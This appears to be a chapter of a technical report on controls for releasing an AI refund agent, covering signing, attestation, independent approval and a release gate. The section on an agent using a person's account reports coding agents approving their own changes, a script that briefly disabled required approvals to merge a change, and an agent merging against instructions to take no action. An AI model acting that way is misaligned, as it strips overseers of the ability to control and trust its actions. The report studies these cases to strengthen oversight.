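### The signed weights and the file that runs

Many people who download a model run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes this copy. Its bytes differ from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

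In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could close this gap by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found weight files in 198. None recorded the environment in which the publisher made the conversion, such as the compiler and its settings. By their standard, which requires a record of every input, an outsider could verify none of the 198.

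Some of the files can be reproduced when enough detail is available. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight from four of the repositories, using only what the publisher had disclosed, and one matched. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of the precision used for each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. The trial shows that small omissions can prevent verification. Because all four repositories came from one publisher, it doesn't show how often fixing such omissions would be enough.

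The person who converted the model could sign the quantized file, but that would only show who published it. Someone who planted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature. If the shop ran its own model, the simplest approach would be to start from signed weights, convert them in its own build pipeline, and run the behavioural tests on the quantized file. The tests would then cover the same bytes that customers use, and the shop wouldn't have to trust a stranger's conversion.

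### What the weights leave out

Signed weights cover only one part of the release bundle, and each of the others needs a slightly different treatment:

| Part | How to bring it under the signature |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | List the file in the manifest and load it only from there |
| Adapter (a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model) | List its digest together with that of the model it modifies |
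| Retrieval data | Sign each version of the document index and open only signed versions |
| Tool permissions | Export the live settings from the payment company, sign them, and compare again at start-up |
| Serving software | List the digests of the program and its settings file |

Permissions are the most awkward because they are stored in another company's system, where somebody can raise a limit without changing any of the shop's files. Live order data can't be signed in advance. The shop can sign the code that looks up an order and that code's permissions, but the results will still vary.

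NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies the model-signing format beyond weights, to packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The signature covers the whole directory because a change to any supporting file can alter what the agent does. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. However, the system identifies tools by module and function name, so a rewritten refund function could pass the check by keeping both. A digest of the tool's code would detect the change.

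### Authority-set integrity

The table above depends on someone listing everything that matters. Suppose the person responsible for the refund limit approves `refund.rego`, which contains the written rule, and the gate records the file's digest. The $100 limit is in the separate threshold file, so someone can raise it after approval and the digest of `refund.rego` will still match.

Hossen gives a precise definition of what the approval should have covered. The authority set *A*(*R*, *t*) contains every file in repository *R* that task *t* is configured to read when it runs. It includes the entrypoint, which is the file presented for approval, and everything the entrypoint leads to. If *S* is the set of files whose contents the approval fixes, then the approval is

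- sound, if *A* ⊆ *S*
- exact, if *S* = *A*

An approval has authority-set integrity when it is sound. If a tool loads every file in a directory, a sound approval must also fix the list of files, so that nobody can add one. Approving `refund.rego` alone is unsound because the rule also reads a threshold file. Approving both files is sound and exact if the rule reads nothing else. Including the team's meeting notes would keep the approval sound but make it inexact, because the rule doesn't read them, and correcting a typo in the notes would then cancel the approval.

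Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the approved run reads, and 296 of those (54.6%) did not change the approved file itself. A check on the approved file alone would have missed these 296 commits, which were ordinary development work rather than attacks.

The exact percentage is less certain than the general finding. Hossen searched for repositories in which one file hands work to others, so they aren't a random sample. Three repositories supplied 203 of the 296 commits, and one of those supplied 130. Excluding that repository lowers the share to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen also applied each repository's latest list of files to its whole history. The sample covers software projects in general, so the share could be higher or lower for an AI system that keeps its prompts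 and limits in separate files.

One way to avoid listing files is to approve a whole commit, which fixes every file in the repository. This is always sound for repository files, but any later change ends the approval. For an approval meant to last while work continues, such as permission for a script to redeploy the agent, the costs in Hossen's sample would be:

| What the approval fixes | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits missed |
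| --- | --- | --- |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Approving whole commits would require almost ten times as many requests as approving authority sets, and people who get that many may stop reading them. For a single release, it adds little work because the shop can approve one commit and run exactly that commit. Hossen recommends this wherever possible.

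When it isn't, naming the set is the difficult part. Hossen checked 30 draft sets by hand, changed 12 and excluded 10, including seven that could not be completed. AI coding agents were also unreliable at this. Over 16 runs of the same deployment task, Codex and Claude Code settled on five different sets of files, and two of the runs left out every file describing the cloud infrastructure. The shop should therefore take the list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs, or from a manifest that someone reviews.

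A repository commit also can't cover what the agent fetches from elsewhere. The refund agent uses a rented model, a document index and settings at the payment company, so parts of the release bundle can still change after someone approves the whole commit.

### Showing what a server is running

Step 6 of the refund tool's journey assumes that the production server performs its checks honestly. Remote attestation lets another machine check this, using a chip that holds its own private key. As the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs and adds the result to a running total:

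*r*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ₋₁ ‖ H(componentₙ))

Here ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Changing, omitting or reordering any component changes the final total. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the total. The random number stops a compromised server from replaying an old report. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the total with the values it expects.

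Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses remote attestation for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple puts a measurement of every production software release in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Before sending a request, the customer's device checks that the server's attested software matches an entry in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. Apple also promised to publish the software itself so that outside researchers can inspect it.

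Apple's system goes further than an ordinary signature because the customer's device refuses to send data to a server running software that isn't listed in the release log, even if Apple runs the server. Customers still have to trust Apple's chips, which produce the reports of what software the server is running, and a listed release can still contain a bug. But Apple would find it much harder to secretly run a special version for one customer, since that version would have to appear in the log.

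Remote attestation covers only what the chip measures. If the shop's server starts from an approved package and then downloads its prompt, the attestation report won't show whether the prompt has changed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's software, weights and complete set of tools before it starts, which is possible when the team knows the tools in advance. It also warns that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent could leak customer records by using one tool that reads them and another that sends email, even if both tools match their approved digests.

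The build platform needs similar protection, because everyone downstream relies on its signature. SLSA's *Current activities* page describes a draft track that would require hardware attestation of the machines that run builds, though the requirements may still change significantly.

### Who holds the key

A signature identifies a key, so its value depends on who can use that key. If the author of version 2 can ask the signing service to sign any file, the signature doesn't show that the file passed through the pipeline. The shop should keep the key in hardware or a service that never reveals it, and accept signing requests only from the release system, not from engineers or the refund agent.

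Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing project, offers an alternative to long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate linking that account to a temporary key. A public log records the signature. There is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign in its name. The log also records the attacker's signatures, but this helps only if the account's owner watches for unexpected entries.

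The verifier must also decide whose signature to accept. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of its model-signing software, the user names the expected identity in the command. IBM's instructions do the same with a specific IBM address. Without this identity check, anyone with an account could sign a malicious model and produce a valid signature.

With long-lived keys, the equivalent problem is whether users can trust the source of the public key. NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from its own services. A user who downloads all three each time relies on those services for both the model and the means of checking it. Saving the certificate once and investigating any change gives more protection against a later break-in.

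### Hosted models

The shop rents its model and never has the weights, so it can't compute their digest. Its signed manifest can record the supplier's name for the model, the requested version and the settings. If the supplier replaces the weights behind that name, every signature in the shop's bundle remains valid.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors cryptographically signed their models' tool calls. Such a signature can show that nobody altered a refund request after the model made it, but outside parties can't verify where the request came from and must rely on the vendor's word. The shop would still not know whether the weights had changed since its tests.

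Stronger evidence would require the supplier's cooperation. The supplier could publish a digest for each version, or file it with an auditor, and then use remote attestation to show that the server answering the shop's requests had loaded the matching weights. Alternatively, the shop could run a downloadable model on its own servers and check the digest each time the model loads, but it would have to manage the hosting and might have to use a weaker model. If neither option is practical, the gate should record the hosted weights as unverified instead of treating a signed model name as proof of them. The approver can then see which part of version 2 might change after the release.

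## Independent approval by a control owner

Signatures can show that version 2's files are the ones the shop tested, but someone still has to decide whether to release them. The tests may have missed something, and the supplier may change the rented model, so that person must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The last of the five requirements gives this decision to someone who wrote no part of the change and is responsible for the safeguard it affects.

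### Controls, owners and separation of duties

A control is a measure that makes a particular loss or error less likely, such as the rule that refunds above $100 need an employee's approval. The control owner is accountable for the control and can refuse changes that affect it. Separation of duties is the rule that nobody can approve their own change.

Accountants relied on this rule long before software existed. A clerk who orders goods, confirms their arrival and pays the invoice can pay a friend for goods that never existed. If three people do those jobs, all three have to take part in the fraud. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson based a model of computer security on such practices. *Commercial Security*, a text from Cambridge University's computer laboratory, summarises their argument that most businesses need accurate records more than secret ones, and that they can check those records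 by counting stock or money.

In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change important data only through certified programs, and a list specifies who may run each program and on which data. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Otherwise, an engineer could approve a new refund tool and then use it to pay themselves.

Businesses often separate duties less strictly than Clark and Wilson's rules require. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions whose separation-of-duties policy is sensible but does not meet those rules. They also discuss dynamic separation of duties, where one person may do either job but not both on the same transaction. This suits a small team, because any engineer can review any colleague's work.

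A control owner has a different job from the other people who check a release:

| Role | Main question | Power over the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code reviewer | Is the code sound, and does it do what its author intended? | Can refuse the code |
| Release manager | Are all the steps complete, and is this a good time to ship? | Can delay the release |
| Control owner | Does the safeguard still work, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Can refuse any change that affects the safeguard |
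| Outside auditor | Did the company follow its own procedures over the past year? | Usually none, because the audit comes later |

A code reviewer could correctly approve a well-written change that raises the refund limit to $1,000, but the control owner decides whether the shop should have that limit.

### Who owns the $100 limit

The finance manager is the best choice for control owner because she is accountable for lost money and gains nothing if version 2 ships early. The engineer who maintains the refund tool understands it best but also writes most of its changes. The head of customer service has a reason to raise the refund limit, since a higher one leaves employees with fewer refunds to approve.

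She doesn't need to approve every change to the agent:

| Change | Does she have to consent? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit in the threshold file | Yes | It changes the rule itself |
| The written rule or the refund tool | Yes | A mistake could let a payment skip the rule |
| The invariant, or the test that $100.01 needs approval | Yes | A weaker check could let a broken tool pass |
| Credentials at the payment company | Yes | The agent might gain another way to move money |
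| The gate's list of required checks and approvers | Yes | Someone could remove her from it |
| The prompt's wording about promised refunds | No | The tool enforces the limit whatever the prompt says. The head of customer service owns the rule against false promises |
| A spelling correction in the greeting | No | It affects neither rule |

Version 2 rewrites the refund tool, so it needs the control owner's approval regardless of its other changes. Her approval should include the bundle's digest so that nobody can reuse the approval for a later bundle.

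### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts all three to AI agents that check other agents' work.

| Kind | For people | For an AI verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | They form their own understanding of the problem | It doesn't see the author's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may use another model |
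| Managerial | They choose what to examine and don't report to the developers' manager | The author's software can't start, configure or stop it |
| Financial | The developers don't control their budget | Its objective doesn't depend on the author's success |

Suppose the reviewer of version 2 reports to the same engineering manager as its author, and that manager has promised the release by Friday. The reviewer may understand the refund tool well enough to be technically independent, but the manager can rush the review, narrow it, or give it to someone more likely to approve. That arrangement is tolerable for ordinary code review, but not as the only check on the refund limit. In a shop with five employees, everyone may report to the shop's owner, which makes full managerial independence impossible. The shop can at least make the finance manager's refusal final unless the shop's owner overrides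 it in writing.

A safety team whose bonus depends on launch dates fails in a different way. It can meet a literal reading of all three requirements by having its own manager, its own methods and a budget that the developers can't touch, but the bonus gives it the same reason to approve a release as the developers have. Sion and April's version of financial independence, which they call incentive independence, would cover this problem. Paying the team for each refusal would reverse the bias, so a salary that doesn't depend on the decision is safer.

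An AI reviewer that uses the same model as the author's coding agent has no managerial independence if that agent writes the reviewer's instructions and can call it again after a refusal. If the reviewer wrongly approves a bad change one time in five, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one approval. Technical independence is harder to judge, because a second copy of the model can read the change in a new conversation but may make the same mistakes as the first.

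### A verifier in a fresh context

Sion and April tested how much a new conversation helps and whether a different model helps more. They used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements, a correct reference version and a set of planted faults. Each fault was a small edit that passed a few basic tests but failed a larger hidden set.

An AI builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the requirements and the basic tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds of corrections. Two verifiers, one using the builder's model and the other using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then started in fresh contexts, without the builder's conversation or tests. Each first wrote tests from the requirements alone. After the researchers had frozen those tests, each verifier read the program and added more. The researchers repeated this five times per service and measured how many planted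 faults each set of tests caught.

| Service | Author of the requirements and faults | Faults | Builder's own tests | Fresh verifier, same model | Fresh verifier, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and payments | Sion and April | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 17 | 84.7% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
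| Average of the services | | 46 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. Sion and April had registered this comparison in advance, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.006). However, the verifier had no advantage on the loans service.

The fresh verifier mostly added tests for things the builder had done correctly but never checked. In the payments service, a label called an idempotency key stops a repeated request from paying twice. The builder correctly tied each key to a user but wrote no test for this, so its tests missed a fault that tied the key to a login session instead. Across this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests caught none of 10 occurrences, while the fresh verifier caught six. The author of version 2 could likewise make amendments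 cancel approvals but write no test for it, and the next engineer could then break it without anyone noticing.

Reading the requirements before the code seems to help the verifier. Of the same-model verifier's 220 detections, 27 came only from tests it wrote before seeing the program, 7 only from tests it wrote afterwards, and 186 from both. Working from the requirements also exposed gaps in them. In all five runs on the payments service, the verifier flagged the question of whether an empty idempotency key was valid, which Sion and April had deliberately left open. A verifier that saw the code from the start never flagged it.

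GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The experiment can't establish why, because it compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, and it also used roughly half as many tokens. A different model should help most when the author's model misunderstands the requirements and a second copy repeats the misunderstanding. The builder's final programs passed every hidden test, so there was little chance to observe this benefit. The results therefore don't show that a same-model reviewer would catch the error when the author's model is wrong.

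Sion and April also tried a gate that blocked a program if any of the verifier's tests failed. With the same-model verifier, it blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of these blocks came only from a defect in the test runner, which called every test without its inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program, including the reference version. The builder's objections exposed the defect. With those tests running properly, the gate still blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs.

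Only 0.7% of this verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to stop a release. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 has about a 50% chance of including at least one wrong test. The shop's gate should therefore mark a test it can't run as "not evaluable" and send disputed tests to a person. Because every final program was correct, nobody knows how many bad releases such a gate would stop.

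### Failures that coincide

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and tend to miss the same ones, more than 1% will get past both. Shared failures also reduce the gain engineers once hoped for from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computers vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each was very reliable by itself, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, reports that each program faced a million tests and that the results rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

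Supporters of N-version programming replied that better development practices could make failures independent. The question matters again because AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, and has also made extra reviews cheaper.

Failures can coincide even if the reviewers never communicate, because some faults are hard for everyone. If *m* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault, and *p* is the average of *m* over all faults, then for two similar reviewers working separately

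Pr[both miss] = E[*m*²] = *p*² + Var(*m*)

Suppose two reviewers check for 100 faults. Each reviewer has a 2% chance of missing each of the 90 easy faults and an 82% chance of missing each of the ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer misses 10% of the faults, but both miss about 6.8%. The second reviewer still helps, though much less than if both missed only 1%, the result of multiplying their average rates.

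The loans service was an extreme case. In the original scoring, the builder's tests and the same-model verifier caught the same 14 faults in every run and always missed the fifteenth, as did GPT-5.5. The finance manager may help more than a third AI reviewer because she can check the work against records the models don't have, such as by comparing last month's refunds with the bank statement.

### An agent with a person's account

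Separation of duties depends on knowing who approved a change. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied this at his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. From 3 October 2026, GitHub required every change to the company's main branch to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the change author's. All 263 changes merged by 16 October, excluding those from bots, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so what was recorded as two people checking each other's work may have been two agents.

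Manji had decided on some of the 71 changes himself and told an agent to submit the approval, and had left the decision on others to agents. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub stored only the account name.

The agents could also change the rule, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, before the rule was consistently in force, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent had merged two changes despite written instructions to research and take no action. In mid-October, an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

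Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and letting only people change the rules, but he had not yet tested these measures. His study covers one small company, and he directed the agents he was studying. Still, one case is enough to show that an approval rule can be correctly enforced without revealing who really made the decision. The shop's finance manager should approve through a login that no agent can use. If the approval would depend on a condition, the manager should refuse and state the condition in the refusal, because the gate treats a conditional approval as a full one.

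### The case against outside approval

The main objection to independent approval is that it may slow releases without making them safer. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises the findings on approval by senior managers or by change advisory boards, which are committees outside the team that wrote the change. Such approval was associated with slower delivery, and DORA found no evidence linking it to fewer failed changes. The data also supported a possible explanation, that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more.

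The findings come from surveys in which people describe their own teams. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* calls the results perceptual and says that interpreting them takes expertise. A correlation also can't show that approval boards cause failures, because a company with frequent outages may add approvals in response. DORA lists this among common mistakes, so outages probably explain some of the approvals. Old systems and strict regulation could also cause both slow approval and unreliable releases.

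The failure rate is also a poor measure of rare, damaging mistakes. Suppose 160 of 10,000 changes fail, and one of those failures does as much damage as the other 159 together. An approver who prevented only that one would halve the total damage but lower the failure rate only from 1.60% to 1.59%, a change too small for a survey to detect.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing technology change* examined records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The regulator questioned how effective the boards were, but these figures don't establish whether they were effective. Firms give their riskiest changes the most scrutiny, so those changes could fail more often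 even if the boards prevented many failures. A board may also reject few changes because teams fix problems before submitting them for review.

Some of the evidence favours oversight. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general was strongly linked with availability. These are also correlations. Together with DORA's findings, they make a fairly good case against sending every change to a distant committee, but they are much less relevant to approval by a finance manager who sees only the changes that affect her own control.

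### Approval for high-risk changes

DORA's advice leaves room for a control owner. It recommends peer review to satisfy separation of duties for routine changes, automated tests to catch most problems, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Kale and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support for selective review. In their tests of monitoring AI agents for covert misbehaviour, according to Jarmak, sending selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1%. The size of the gain may not carry over to software releases.

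The pipeline should use the list of files that the refund rule depends on to decide which changes are high-risk, because an author in a hurry has a reason to call a change routine. In Hossen's sample of repositories, about one commit in ten touched such a file. The finance manager should control the list and review any change that the pipeline can't classify. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo it. By that standard, a change to the refund tool deserves more attention than a change to the greeting, since the shop may never recover money it has paid out.

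Automated evidence can also make each approval faster. The finance manager probably can't read Rego or TLA+, but she can read a page with the live limit, the results for $100.00 and $100.01, the bounds of the model check, any disputed tests, and the unverified parts of the bundle. If she is often away, the shop should name a deputy with the same independence. It shouldn't treat her silence as consent. Anyone should be able to switch off the refund tool without asking her, because waiting for approval could do more harm than a mistaken shutdown.

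### Approval by habit

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

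Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or deadline pressure, so it isn't proof that the agent should be given more freedom.

Neither study shows what share of approvals go wrong, because one started from reported problems and the other relied on people's own accounts. Permission prompts also arrive far more often than requests to approve a release. But release approvals can become routine too. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed afterwards, and 29 of those changes only brought in updates from the main branch. One engineer said that reapproving unchanged work took "close to zero effort".

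Telling approvers to be careful probably won't help much. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes had worse consequences. In a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, exercises that made people think before relying on the AI reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective versions least. Neither team studied release approvals, but the question "Which test shows that a $100.01 refund needs approval?" is harder to answer by habit than "Have you reviewed this release?"

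### When an approver can change the outcome

Even an attentive approver may have no real influence. Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems, and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. Software reviewers have some advantages, because they can inspect the exact change and delay it while they run more tests.

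Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. Jarmak turns them into questions about a running system, and the shop can test each one:

| Condition | What it means | Test at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The approver can stop or change the action | Refuse a release in staging, then try every other route to deployment |
| Epistemic access | The approver can see the relevant evidence in time | Ask the finance manager to find the live limit and the result for $100.01 |
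| Self-control | The approver can decide freely | Check whether a missed deadline counts as approval and whether she has ever felt able to refuse |
| Fitting intentions | The approver means to do this job and is prepared for it | Ask her which risk she is checking for |

No experiments support the framework, so meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee good decisions, though it does rule out some empty ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly argues that permission prompts are useful only when they change what the agent ends up doing.

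The shop can also test whether the finance manager notices planted faults, for example by occasionally sending her a staging release whose threshold file contains $1,000, or one with no result for $100.01. This would show whether an approver who rejects nothing is seeing only good changes or failing to read them, which the FCA's figures on boards do not. Catching one fault would prove little, because an approver who misses half of all faults would have a 50% chance of catching a single planted one, but only about a 3% chance of catching five in a row.

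## Combining the checks into one release decision

Version 2 could pass all five checks and still be unsafe to release. The behavioural tests might have used last week's prompt, or the finance manager might have approved a bundle with an older refund tool. The gate therefore has to confirm that every result applies to the same bundle, is still current, and came from the right system or person.

### The gate as a predicate

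A predicate is a condition that is either true or false. Let *d* be the digest of the signed manifest that lists every part of the bundle, and let spec(*d*) be the digest of the specification that the manifest names. If *K* is the set of required checks, the gate releases the bundle at time *t* only if

(∀*k* ∈ *K*)(∃*a*) Counts(*a*, *k*, *d*, *t*) ∧ approvers(*d*) ∩ authors(*d*) = ∅

In words, every required check needs an attestation that counts, and nobody who approved the bundle wrote any of it. An attestation *a* counts towards check *k* if

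valid(*a*, *k*) ∧ pass(*a*) ∧ *t* < expiry(*a*) ∧ subject(*a*) ∈ {*d*, spec(*d*)}

Every attestation must name *d* as its subject except the model check, which can name the specification instead because TLC does not process the rest of the bundle. Approval is a required check, so a bundle with no approvers fails.

The gate should accept a valid signature only if it comes from a key trusted for that check. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when evidence justifies a merge, a release or a similar step. Under these rules, each source of evidence can establish only a fixed list of things, so a test system's signature can't replace a person's approval. Koch has implemented the rules as code with tests, but has no evidence yet from production use.

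The predicate as written requires only one passing attestation, so an engineer could repeat a failed test until it passes. Koch prevents this by blocking any claim that has both a pass and a failure. The shop's gate can do the same. If the failure came from a broken test runner, someone other than the author can withdraw that result and record the reason.

The list of authors should include everyone who changed any part of the bundle since the last release, and anyone who directed a coding agent to do so. Otherwise, an engineer could have an agent write the refund tool and then approve it as an independent reviewer.

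When the predicate is false, a failed check blocks the release, while a missing, expired or inconclusive result goes to a person.

### Version 2 at the gate

The gate takes the evidence in this order:

| Step | Evidence for version 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Manifest | Every file matches its digest. The gate records the hosted weights as unverified |
| Model check | No violation with up to five refunds, for the specification that the manifest names |
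| Written rule | $100.00 allowed and $100.01 denied, with the live threshold file |
| Model behaviour | No false promise of approval in 3,000 test conversations |
| Conformance | The tool accepted all 22 permitted steps and rejected the other 43, and the staging logs match the specification |
| Approval | The finance manager approved the new tool and the head of customer service approved the new prompt. Neither wrote any part of version 2 |

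Approval comes last because the approvers need to see the other results. The gate should reject an approval that is older than the evidence it relies on.

The results also need different expiry times. A model check stays valid until the specification changes. The behavioural results might expire after a week, because the supplier can change the hosted model. The record of the agent's permissions at the payment company might expire after a few minutes. Koch recommends rechecking the digest, the policy and the approver's authority immediately before the release takes effect, because any of them may have changed after the gate's decision.

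The gate then signs a record of its decision, so the production server can verify one signature instead of six sets of evidence. SLSA (2025) demonstrates a similar arrangement where one policy checks attestations from several stages and produces a signed summary. SLSA's *Verification summary* format includes the artifact's digest, the verifier, the time, the policy's digest, the attestations used, and a result of "passed" or "failed".

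### A prompt edit after approval

An hour after the approvals, an engineer adds a sentence to the prompt: "Reassure customers that large refunds usually go through." This changes the manifest's digest from *d* to *d*′.

| Evidence | Does it count for *d*′? |
| --- | --- |
| Model check | Yes, because *d*′ names the same specification |
| Tests of the written rule | No, but they take seconds to repeat |
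| Behavioural tests | No, and the new sentence could well cause false promises |
| Conformance | No |
| Signature on the manifest | No |
| Both approvals | No |

The finance manager has to approve *d*′ even though she wouldn't normally need to approve a change of wording. The new refund tool is still part of the bundle, and no bundle containing it has gone live. The second approval should be quick if she can see that only one sentence has changed.

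The predicate discards some evidence that is still good. A new sentence in the prompt can't affect the policy engine's decision on a $100.01 request, or how the refund tool responds to a script. To avoid repeating slow tests, the test system could issue a new attestation for *d*′ that cites the old result and confirms that nothing the test depends on has changed. This is only safe if the list of dependencies is complete. Koch lists the model, tools, data and environment as possible dependencies, as well as the source code, and recommends repeating more of the checks whenever the list might be incomplete.

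### Institutional attestation

A design from June 2026 applies a similar predicate to actions that AI agents take. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions control powerful professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, but nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning. His design, called institutional attestation, works the same way:

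1. The agent declares one action, such as deploying software to production. A central service called the hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services called oracles. Each oracle checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies every signature, confirms that the identifiers match the request, and rejects the request if any evidence has expired or is missing. It then combines the verified facts into one record.
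4. A fixed policy turns those facts into a decision, which is always the same for the same facts. The default is to deny.
5. If the policy allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission for it. The hub also adds the decision to a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the earlier ones, so anyone who changes an old entry invalidates those after it.

The agent delivers the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the oracles' keys. It also has no standing permission to deploy anything.

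The worked example is a deployment policy written in Cedar, which allows the deployment only if all six of these conditions hold:

| Oracle | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous integration | The tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code |
| Code review | At least two approvals and no unresolved comments |
| Security scan | No critical vulnerabilities and no high-severity ones |

The shop would need to add two conditions before using this policy. The first would tie each signed answer to the build being deployed. The answers in the example contain the request's identifier but no digest of the software, so an honest oracle could report on yesterday's build while the hub deploys today's. The second would check whether an approval came from the author, since the policy now only counts approvals.

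Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub controls only actions listed as high-risk. It can verify that an oracle signed a fact but not that the fact is true, so a compromised oracle or a stolen key defeats any condition that relies on it. Facts can also change between the check and the action, and an expiry time shortens that gap without closing it. The policy itself may be wrong, and an agent could reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each meet the rules. Collecting the evidence also takes time, which may not be worthwhile for routine actions.

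The public code is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements of how many bad actions it stops or how long it takes. Salfeld-Nebgen also says the individual techniques are well established and several other 2026 preprints contain closely related ideas. The design is therefore useful mainly for showing clearly how the parts fit together.

The protection gained by combining checks depends heavily on the oracles being separate. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, give the example of an attacker who compromises a vulnerability scanner but still can't deploy anything, because the policy also requires evidence from the build system and the testers. If one administrator controls all three, the attacker needs only that administrator's account.

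### What each change has to repeat

Every change to the bundle needs a new manifest and signature. This table gives the other checks the shop would repeat, assuming that it has a complete list of what each result depends on:

| Change | Model check | Written-rule tests | Behavioural tests | Conformance | Approver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, or a new hosted version | Keep | Keep | Repeat | Repeat full conversations | Head of customer service |
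| Prompt | Keep | Keep | Repeat | Repeat full conversations | Head of customer service |
| Tool permission | Repeat, with any new action added | Repeat | Repeat if the model can do something new | Repeat | Finance manager |
| Threshold | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Finance manager |
| Urgent fix | Repeat if the design changed | Repeat before release | Repeat afterwards, under a waiver | Script before release, full conversations afterwards | Owner of the affected control, or a deputy |

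The model check has to cover any new permission. For example, if the agent gains access to store credit, it has a second way to give away money, and the specification has to include that second way.

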